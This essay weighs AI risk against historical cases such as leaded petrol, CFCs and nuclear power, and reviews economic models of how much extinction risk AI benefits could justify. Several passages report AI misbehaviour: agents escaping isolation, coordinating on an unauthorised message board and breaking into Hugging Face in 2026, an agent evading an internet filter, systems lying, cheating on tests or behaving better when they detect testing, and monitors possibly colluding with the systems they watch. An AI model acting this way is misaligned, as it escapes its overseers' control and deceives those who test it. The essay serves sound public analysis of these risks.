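In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, feared that people who wanted to shut down chatbots were making the same mistake as the campaigners against nuclear power. He writes that the activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. But in his account, they made reactors slow and expensive to build, which pushed countries into burning more fossil fuel and so helped to cause today's climate crisis.

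Aaronson's argument holds only if the anti-nuclear campaign did more harm than the reactors would have done. That is plausible because coal is far deadlier than nuclear power, though expensive borrowing and weak demand also stopped many reactors. His argument also depends on AI sharing whatever made the fear of reactors excessive, which is much harder to defend. A reactor accident damages one region, and engineers elsewhere learn from it. Aaronson doesn't claim that AI could never do worse. He even allows that his judgment of the campaign might be reversed if global warming turned out to prevent an ice age, and he distrusts confident forecasts of utopia as much as forecasts of doom.

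As far as Aaronson knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody, so he asked whether curiosity shouldn't outweigh fear until it did, say, 0.001% of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. For cars, which kill about 1.2 million people a year, that would be 12 deaths a year. Several families have since sued OpenAI over suicides that they blame on ChatGPT, so the harm may no longer be far below his threshold. Even if it is, his test is a poor guide because it counts only harm that has already happened, so nuclear weapons would have passed it until the bombing of Hiroshima.

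Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts the point about nuclear power and adds that excessive caution has also held back medical research and housing. He denies that this settles anything about AI, because people can also use what they know about the particular case. For example, if Osama bin Laden opened a laboratory to make a supervirus, it would be reasonable to stop him even if interfering with science usually does more harm than good. Alexander thinks AI is a special case because other technologies fail in predictable and limited ways, whereas a faulty AI might pretend to work well until it could do the most damage.

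He then admits that opponents of every technology may have a story about why theirs is special, and moves on to a separate argument, that we should never stake everything on one bet. He may have given up the first argument too easily, because specific knowledge can be combined with the record. Suppose people are right about one in every 100 technologies they fear will cause a catastrophe. For the next technology they fear, the odds of catastrophe start at 1 to 99. Evidence that is ten times as likely to turn up with a catastrophic technology as with a safe one would raise those odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

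Bin Laden's laboratory is an easy case because the evidence is thousands of times as likely if the project is dangerous as if it is safe. A frightening story barely changes the odds, because people told frightening stories about safe technologies too. Alexander's claim about deception is better than a story because researchers can test it. Some AI systems have already behaved deceptively in tests, which no reactor has ever done. But deception in a test is far from planning a catastrophe, so people can reasonably disagree about how much it should change the odds.

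### Leaded petrol and the prophets of doom

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the record to support the opposite conclusion. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Developers make an AI by adjusting trillions of numbers until its output is useful, and nobody understands what happens inside, so nobody can tell what goals it will end up pursuing. People can study and fix the system's failures while it is weak, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will not get a second attempt once it is far more capable than they are.

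*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses history to explain why companies would go ahead with something so dangerous. According to the India's World review of the same title, the book cites Midgley, who took a holiday to recover from lead poisoning and then went back to promoting leaded petrol as safe. The inference is that people who profit from a product tend to play down its dangers, so it isn't reassuring that clever people keep building AI. This is a good reply to anyone who says the experts must know what they are doing, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, because companies also describe their products as safe when they are.

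AI companies also fit the lead industry's pattern poorly. Kehoe spent about forty years denying that leaded petrol was dangerous. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* describes several Anthropic employees announcing that the kind of AI they are building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport himself thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build superintelligence. Such warnings could also be a form of advertising, since they imply that the technology is powerful. The physicists of the Manhattan Project may be a closer comparison. They knew what an atomic bomb would do and built it partly because they feared Germany would build one first.

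Reviewers replied that predictions of doom have a bad record of their own. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, mentions Malthus's forecast of overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and Yudkowsky's own earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. He adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. He also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate for an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%, or 9% among those who had thought hard about the question. The higher figure may arise because thinking about the danger makes people more worried, but people who are already worried probably also think about it more.

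Ben Landau-Taylor gives the fullest version of this reply in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He writes that after the First World War, nearly every Western thinker began to worry that new weapons would end civilisation. The British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. The Second World War killed around 7% of Europeans, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War did, when armies fought with pikes and muskets. Later generations expected radioactive fallout to cover the Earth, overpopulation to cause mass starvation in the 1970s, and industry to run out of metals.

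Landau-Taylor sees the same pattern each time. Careful thinkers show that a catastrophe is possible in principle, others leap to the claim that it is coming soon, and the public loses interest after twenty or thirty years. He concedes that technology's power to destroy keeps growing and that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. He advises rejecting any argument for doom that leaves out a step, even if it includes many graphs.

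That is sensible advice, but he counts some predictions as failures too readily. He includes pollution among the false apocalypses and notes that factories have replaced CFCs, but they did so because governments believed the warning and signed a treaty. He also treats nuclear winter as discredited, although the National Academies still regard the amount of soot as an open question. Suppose ten predicted catastrophes haven't happened. If four were baseless, people averted three, and the other three could still occur, only four of the ten were false alarms. The record also has survivorship bias, since nobody would be left to record that a prediction of human extinction had come true. *Memetic Judo #1* calls the argument from failed prophecies technically valid but weak, because it only extends a past trend.

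The failures count heavily against near-certain forecasts such as Yudkowsky's estimate of doom, which Shariatmadari puts above 99%. If forecasts made with that much confidence were reliable, even one or two failures would be surprising. But if each of 20 forecasts had only a 5% chance of being right, all 20 would fail 36% of the time, so the record is hardly any reason to doubt the surveyed researchers' 5%.

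Aaronson has become more worried. In his 2025 blog post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which shares its title with the book, he observes that AI systems have begun to lie to people in pursuit of goals and to cheat on their own tests, as Yudkowsky predicted decades earlier. He still doubts the full story of doom, especially that an AI would invent self-replicating machines that cover the Earth within days, because he expects practical obstacles to slow it down. But he now thinks governments should be more cautious, and wishes he had reached that view sooner.

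### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, place AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, because turning a new method into products takes longer than inventing it, and people need longer still to reorganise their work around those products. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours.

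If AI spreads slowly, regulators have time to respond to its harms, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of those harms to be familiar, such as inequality, job losses and surveillance. For accidents, they think AI is more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons. A country that runs unsafe reactors mainly endangers itself, so governments never raced one another to build them. They exclude military AI from this comparison. The comparison also depends on harm staying local, but Chernobyl's fallout crossed much of Europe, and software can cross borders far more easily.

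They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI works against its makers' intentions on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also doubt that anyone would put a badly misaligned system in charge of anything important. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips soon broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it a bigger job.

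This reasoning assumes that AI does its harm after people have chosen to use it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was still testing the hacking skills of its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own), they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models shared by developers. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Slow adoption offered no protection because the attack happened before anyone had put these agents to use outside testing.

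The intrusion undermines Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* even more. This hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book stated that language models have no ability to act in the world. The review makes a better point about definitions. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it, but Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without driving a car. So greater intelligence, in the everyday sense, need not bring a drive to control things. Developers are nevertheless adding the ability to steer on purpose, because customers will pay for AI that completes tasks.

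Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that the agents did a familiar kind of harm, and that OpenAI stopped them. They have also made predictions that others can check, which few people on any side have done. One is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. This doesn't refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out in advance. But it makes it harder to believe that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion.

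### Six conditions applied to AI

AI can cause several kinds of harm, which resemble different past cases. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) compares an AI that designs biological weapons to mustard gas, whose only purpose was to hurt people, and autonomous drones to dynamite, which both builders and armies used. It compares leaded petrol to a program that Amazon tested for screening job applicants. The program learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men, and marked women down. So the six conditions that helped to end earlier harms can be met for some uses of AI and not for others.

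*Is the harm visible early?* A break-in can be discovered within days. Slower harms, such as loneliness among people who talk mainly to AI companions, could be as hard to notice as the effects of lead. Some AI systems can also detect when researchers are testing them, and behave better during the tests. This can conceal harm in a way that none of the earlier technologies could, and makes the condition harder to meet.

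*Can people trace the cause?* CFCs are the closest match, because chemists found the evidence once they looked for it. AI agents leave records of their messages and commands, which METR used to reconstruct the July attack. Establishing why the agents did it is much harder. If AI lowered wages or changed how people vote, researchers would have to separate its influence from many others, as Needleman had to with lead.

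*Can people reverse the effects?* A company can switch off a faulty AI service in minutes, which makes it easier to reverse than any of the three old cases. But the company can't recall a model that people have downloaded or stolen, just as DuPont couldn't recall CFCs from the atmosphere, and copies of a model don't break down after a century as CFCs do. If people lost control of an AI far more capable than themselves, they might never regain it. The right comparison for that harm is a nuclear war or something worse, since even the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled leaves more than a billion survivors.

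*Is there a substitute?* Sometimes there is. Specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which can't make plans, could provide some of the cures people hope to get from general AI. They would probably take more time and money, so the choice resembles the one between ethanol and lead. As with nuclear weapons, a country or company that wants AI to outdo a rival has no such substitute, because a weaker system wouldn't give it the advantage.

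*Are there few producers?* At the frontier there currently are, as there were with CFCs. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models, which requires enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Yudkowsky and Soares would use this to enforce a worldwide halt. According to Reason, which calls the plan authoritarian, they want to ban anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips without oversight, and would bomb rogue data centres if necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor object that restricting AI would concentrate power and leave defenders with worse tools than determined attackers. Another drawback, as with lead, is that the few producers control most of the evidence about their own products. The number of producers may also not stay small, since models that anyone can download are not far behind the best.

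*Does anybody have the power to act?* A government can stop a company on its own territory, as the United States did with leaded petrol. It can't stop a foreign rival, so in a race between countries AI resembles nuclear weapons. Changing Lanes cites mustard gas as a hopeful precedent, because countries agreed to ban its use in war in 1925, 12 years after a laboratory accident showed how badly it could injure people. But the treaty didn't ban its manufacture, and Italy used it in Ethiopia ten years later. A treaty on AI would have to restrict development, and inspectors can find a data centre more easily than they can tell what is running inside it.

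AI's everyday harms therefore look about as correctable as those of leaded petrol or CFCs, and some look easier to correct. The prospects are much worse for loss of control, because AI can conceal the danger, nobody could reverse the result, and competition discourages any one developer from stopping.

### Early warnings and AI as a detector

Warnings about superintelligence have at least come before anyone has built it, whereas the first warning about CFCs came 46 years after their invention. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage.

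Early warning is not enough. Yandell Henderson warned about leaded petrol two years after it went on sale, yet Kovarik finds in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* that challenges from scientists, courts and regulators had no influence for fifty years. A warning can even bring the danger closer. Landau-Taylor argues that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk to found the companies now building advanced AI. Similarly, in 1939 Leo Szilard helped Einstein write to President Roosevelt to warn that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American programme.

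AI's other advantage is that it can help find its own faults. Lovelock had to invent an instrument before anyone could detect CFCs in ocean air, but developers can already use one AI to check another. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Google has used language models to find security flaws in widely used software before attackers do. Developers can also examine the inside of a system they suspect of deception, which gives them an advantage over anyone trying to catch a human liar.

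How much this helps depends on whether the checkers fail independently. If two AI monitors each miss 5% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, only 0.25% get past both. If they have the same blind spots because developers trained them in similar ways, 5% still get through. The agents that cooperated against Hugging Face are a reason to worry that a monitor could help the system it is supposed to watch, which would be worse.

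### Whether correction worked in 2026

The July attack began on the 11th. Hugging Face made it public on the 16th. On the 20th, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

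In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

This was very fast by the standards of earlier technologies. Containing the July attack took nine days, compared with 61 years for leaded petrol in the United States. Both companies also published embarrassing findings and gave up valuable training time. This is evidence against the view that AI companies will behave like the lead industry, which hid research for decades.

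The August pause didn't remove the problem. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, another agent got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, and Reuters reported that it had shelved its next model, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The repeated escape counts against correction, but shelving the model counts in its favour, because this time the developer found the fault before release.

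The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and restart. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Later that month six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Nobody had the power to block a release, as Frances Kelsey did when she kept thalidomide off the market.

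So correction had worked on the incidents of 2026, but not yet on their cause. The most useful evidence now would be whether the number of escapes per running agent falls, and whether a company keeps to a pause while a rival carries on. Faster detection won't be enough if the danger grows more quickly than detection improves. Suppose the damage an escaped agent can do in a day doubles every six months, while the time developers need to catch it halves every year. After three years, the agent can do 64 times as much damage per day but is loose for an eighth as long, so each escape does eight times as much harm.

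## Calculating how much risk AI abundance is worth

Even if developers get better at catching escaped agents, some risk of catastrophe will remain, so people have to decide how much risk the benefits would justify. In published calculations, the largest acceptable chance of human extinction ranges from zero to almost 100%. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what people would gain from AI, how much they would value those gains, and whose lives count.

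### Why a gambler shouldn't stake everything

Scott Alexander argues against staking everything on one bet in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a gambler who starts with $1,000 and can bet once a day on a coin toss, either doubling her stake or losing it. She is slightly psychic and guesses right 75% of the time, so every dollar she stakes becomes $1.50 on average. Staking everything each day gives her the highest average, about $7,600 after five tosses. But that average is high only because she has a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of winning all five tosses and ending up with $32,000. The other 76% of the time, she loses everything.

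In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out how much a gambler should stake. If she bets a fraction f of her money each time, a win multiplies it by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many tosses she wins about three-quarters of her bets, so her money grows at this rate per toss (ln is the natural logarithm):

growth = 0.75 × ln(1 + f) + 0.25 × ln(1 − f)

Growth is fastest when a slightly larger stake would add as much through wins as it would take away through losses:

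0.75 / (1 + f) = 0.25 / (1 − f)

Solving this gives f = 0.5, so she should stake half her money on each toss. Her money then typically grows by about 14% a toss, turning $1,000 into about $690,000 after 50 tosses. If she stakes 90% instead, her money typically shrinks by 9% a toss, although the average over all possible outcomes still rises by 45% a toss.

Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets, and that society mostly recovered from the ones it lost, including leaded petrol, CFCs and thalidomide. But pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything. If society tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50% chance of going badly, a few people would die in accidents and everyone else would live in safety and abundance. If it tried ten like AI with the same odds, it would have one chance in 1,024 of surviving them all.

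The Kelly rule supports this argument less directly than it seems to, because it applies to a long series of bets and superintelligence may be a single one. At even odds, a single gamble would leave a 50% chance of survival, which is terrible but far better than the one in 1,024 chance of surviving ten. People also can't follow the rule by staking only half of humanity.

For a single bet, the Kelly rule suits only someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her money, so that every doubling is worth the same to her. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so she would refuse any bet that might ruin her completely, however small the chance. Applying the rule to extinction would have ruled out even the first vaccination, which Alexander says had something like a one in 100 billion chance of creating a germ that killed everybody. He doesn't object to that risk, and he would find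 a world that never tries to build AI depressing. He must therefore think a large enough benefit can outweigh some risk of extinction, but he can't use the Kelly rule to calculate how large the benefit must be.

A weaker version of his argument still holds. Risks of extinction add up, because people can't use the benefits of one technology to recover from extinction caused by the next. Ten technologies that each carry a 1% risk of extinction together carry a risk of almost 10%, even if each looks worth the risk by itself.

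### How long to run a dangerous AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, makes the size of the stake adjustable by letting society choose how many years to run a powerful AI. While it runs, each person's consumption grows at a rate g a year, and there is a chance δ each year that it kills everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and danger come at once and that survivors keep the same consumption for ever. If being dead has a value of zero, society should choose T to make this as large as possible:

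e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u(c) is utility, the satisfaction a person gets from consuming c a year, and u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar. Running the AI slightly longer costs δ × u(c) in added danger and brings g × c × u′(c) in growth. It is worth continuing until the cost equals the gain, which gives Jones's condition:

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Economists estimate it from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Jones uses a typical figure of $10 million for the remaining life of a 40-year-old American, who has about 40 years left, which works out to $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

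If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. Society should then keep the AI running until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5. Americans already value a year of life at more than five years of consumption, so they should never switch the AI on.

How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on *risk aversion* (γ), a number for how fast extra consumption loses its value to a person. Let c = 1 stand for today's American average. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, and v(c) = 6 + ln c. That reaches ten when ln c is 4, which means consumption has grown 55-fold. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The results for 10% growth are:

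| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk accepted, at 1% a year | Total extinction risk accepted, at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | None |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | None |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | None |

People with γ = 2 accept so little risk because their utility has an upper limit. The average American already has 6 units of utility, and even infinite wealth would raise that only to 7. At γ = 1 utility has no limit, so enough growth can justify almost any risk.

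The accepted risk of 33% also depends heavily on the yearly risk. At 1.6% a year instead of 1%, people with γ = 1 should run the AI for two and a half years instead of 40, and accept a total risk of about 4%. Jones says he made up the figures of 1% and 2% to illustrate the trade-off, so the 33% is not his estimate of an acceptable risk.

Evidence about γ is mixed. Stevenson and Wolfers found that each doubling of income goes with about the same rise in reported wellbeing, which fits γ = 1. But survey answers may not show how much risk to their lives people would accept. Someone with γ = 1 would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists use values above 1.

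He also points out that poorer people should accept more danger, since extra money is worth more to them. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. Even at a 2% yearly risk, she would want the AI to run for about five years, with a total risk of 10%. But below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, the formula implies that life is worse than death, which hardly anyone living on that income would accept.

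### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second version of the model, AI may also help people live longer. Society now faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI, and consumption would grow by 2% a year without it. Jones supposes that AI might halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest risk worth taking:

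| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Infinite wealth, same lifespan | Infinite wealth, doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people with γ = 2, living twice as long is worth far more than infinite wealth. Extra wealth adds less and less to well-being, but in this model a person's 150th year is as good as her 50th, apart from a small discount for being further away. A simple calculation explains most of the jump in acceptable risk. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births. Adding a 1% death rate makes the total 2%, so a constant yearly benefit is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times its yearly value. Doubling lifespans cuts the death rate to 0.5%, which raises this to 1/0.015, or 67 times. Since 50 is 25% less than 67, longer life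 alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction.

Giving more weight to the future can make people either more or less cautious. When Jones lowers the discount rate to −0.45%, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. If AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. This is because fewer deaths at the same birth rate make the population grow faster for ever, and a low discount rate gives the extra people enormous weight. The rise depends on assuming that death rates would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans a century later anyway, developing AI would risk an almost endless future to get that benefit a century sooner.

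The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that this view would justify more caution.

In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, the economist Tom Houlden (2024) lets the economy in Jones's first version grow 2% a year while the AI is off. With γ close to 1, a 1% yearly risk and 10% growth from AI, this cuts the time society should run the AI from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 or 3, the change means society should never start the AI. People who refuse the AI still get richer, only more slowly, so the counterfactual matters as much here as it did for leaded petrol.

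Houlden also considers pausing to make the AI safer. A six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by 5% or 10% helps in some of the cases he tries, but in most of them the loss from delayed growth outweighs the benefit of the added safety. He later found that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which a longer pause was the best choice.

### A cure for ageing and a 97% risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) counts years of life instead of money and finds that even a very high risk can be worth taking. He argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades unless somebody stops ageing. He considers only people alive today, although his earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who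 might live in the future.

They have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If people would live only another 60 years instead of 1,400, the condition is (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to 33%.

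Most of the difference comes from the assumed cure for ageing, and even a small chance of a cure produces a very high limit. Suppose a successful launch had a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gave them 60. The average would be 194 years, so launching would lengthen the average life at any risk below 79%. The average is high only because of an unlikely success, as it is for the gambler who stakes everything.

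People also don't have to choose between launching at once and never launching. Bostrom supposes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. At a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, of whom a fifth would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss is also about 2%. The exact rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to:

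p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
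| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the waits are short, either because the risk falls so fast that people soon have little to gain from waiting longer, or because it falls too slowly to be worth waiting for. But the risk at launch can still be high. Someone who starts with a 50% risk, cuts it by 10% a year and waits the recommended 9.4 years still takes a 19% chance of killing everyone.

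### How the timing depends on values

How much people care about distant years can change whether they should launch superintelligence now or wait. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom finds that people should launch immediately if they value every year of life equally, but wait 29 years if they discount the future by 3% a year. With that discount, they should still launch immediately if life after superintelligence is twice as good. If they are also moderately averse to risk, they should wait 4.4 years.

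The 3% discount makes such a difference because it shrinks 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, but 40 years only to about 18. Without better quality of life or any progress on safety, the largest acceptable risk then drops from the 97% in Bostrom's simplest calculation to 44%.

Bostrom takes his figure for risk aversion, a γ of 0.26, from studies of how people value extra years of life. (Jones's γ concerns consumption, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.) Someone with a γ of 0.26 would accept up to a 40% chance of dying now in return for doubling her remaining lifespan. Bostrom says few people would take that gamble at 50%, and many would surely refuse it at 40%. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance has a γ of about 0.85, and the risk she should take to live 1,400 years instead of 40 falls from 97% to about 42%. In either case, applying a preference about decades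 to many centuries is speculative.

People's interests also differ. If a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, someone with five years left to live should want to launch at once, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. This assumes they would share in the benefits. If only a quarter of people received the cure, average life expectancy could still rise enormously, while everyone else took the same risk without benefiting.

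Bostrom advises moving quickly until superintelligence is ready and then pausing before using it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest then, because researchers can study the actual system and use it in their research. In many of the cases he considers, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

He also assumes that researchers can test the system, and that its chance of failing each test equals its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, so passing one test barely helps researchers tell them apart. Real tests could be even less informative, because a dangerous system that reliably detected them could pass every time.

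Bostrom writes that his figures don't by themselves support any particular policy, since nobody controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do harm. Such a pause might come too early and discredit later pauses, push development into secret military projects, or never end. He thinks a leading company that uses its lead to work on safety would avoid many of these problems, but that such leads are now only a few months.

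### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström describes the position Bostrom's paper defends as abhorrent. He accepts that aligned superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives. He mainly objects that the calculation leaves out most of what people care about, starting with future generations. Bostrom says he has set them aside, but Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first, when policymakers may act on it.

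The omission matters most when people decide how long to wait. In the case where Bostrom's rule is to launch after 9.4 years at a 19% risk, waiting another 20 years would cut the risk to about 2%. It would also reduce the average remaining lifespan of people alive today from about 910 years to 680, because many more would die before the launch. Someone who cares only about those people should refuse the extra wait, but anyone who cares about humanity's survival could easily think the lower risk is worth losing a quarter of an enormous lifespan.

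The acceptable risk depends heavily on how much people value humanity's survival. Suppose humanity would certainly survive without superintelligence, and a person values that survival as much as F extra years of her own life. The largest risk she should take is then 1,360 / (1,400 + F). This limit is 97% if F is 0, 94% if F is 40, and 1.3% if F is 100,000.

The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that extinction matters so much morally that people can't judge AI the way they judge housing or medicine. Most people care what happens to their children and grandchildren, even though governments spend little on people who might live thousands of years from now. Bostrom answers that younger people also care about their parents and grandparents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, so these concerns may roughly cancel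 out. But this applies only to concern for people alive today. A grandmother who hopes her family will continue for centuries has a reason for caution that his calculation leaves out.

Häggström also doubts that people want what the calculation assumes they want. He guesses, plausibly, that an average person would think it crazy to be asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for a life of 1,000 years, and wouldn't answer even 1%. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He takes this as evidence that old people value living longer. It also suggests that they would give up little of the life they have for a better one, which weakens his argument that better quality of life justifies extra risk.

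Häggström's other objection is about consent. A surgeon normally operates only on a patient who agrees, but a company that launched superintelligence would be operating on everybody. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That wouldn't protect a minority who refused, and no existing institution could hold a worldwide vote. Still, his objection holds even if Bostrom's figures are right, because nobody has the right to take a gamble for other people just because it would benefit them on average.

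The conclusion about timing also depends on ageing remaining incurable without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that people should wait longer if other medicine starts to extend lives. If such medicine achieved the 1,400-year life expectancy he uses in 30 years, about 47% of people now alive would survive until then, so the average remaining lifespan without superintelligence would be around 680 years instead of 40. The largest risk worth taking for an immediate launch would fall from 97% to 51%. Nobody knows whether such a cure is possible in 30 years, but specialised AI that can't take over the world might make it more likely.

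### Which inputs the historical record can supply

Past data can supply several of the numbers in these calculations, including ordinary economic growth, death rates and what people pay to avoid small risks. They also give some evidence about γ, but only for incomes people have had. No society has been 55 times richer than America is today, so nobody has observed how much people would value such wealth.

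American road deaths per mile fell by about 95% in roughly 90 years, or a little over 3% a year. If a 50% risk from AI fell at that rate, Bostrom's rule would be to launch after five or six years, when the chance of killing everyone would still be slightly more than 40%. But engineers made cars safer partly by studying crashes, which they couldn't do after an AI disaster that killed everyone.

History is only a partial guide to the size of the medical benefit. Global life expectancy has risen by about 40 years since 1900, so a gain of 20 years, which would justify a risk of 33%, is within the range of past experience, but a lifespan of 1,400 years is outside it. We also can't reliably estimate the chance of extinction from past inventions, since none of them has caused one and nobody would remain to record it. Data can't settle how much future people matter or whose consent is necessary.

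These other inputs can decide the answer even when people agree about the danger. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5%, the median estimate in the survey of AI researchers. With γ = 2 and no change in lifespan, Jones's limit for 10% growth is 4.9%, so the gamble is slightly too dangerous. If AI would also double lifespans, the limit rises to 29%, and the gamble is easily worth taking. On Bostrom's assumptions, with safety improving by 10% a year, people should launch at once. Someone who values humanity's survival as much as 100,000 years of her own life should refuse.
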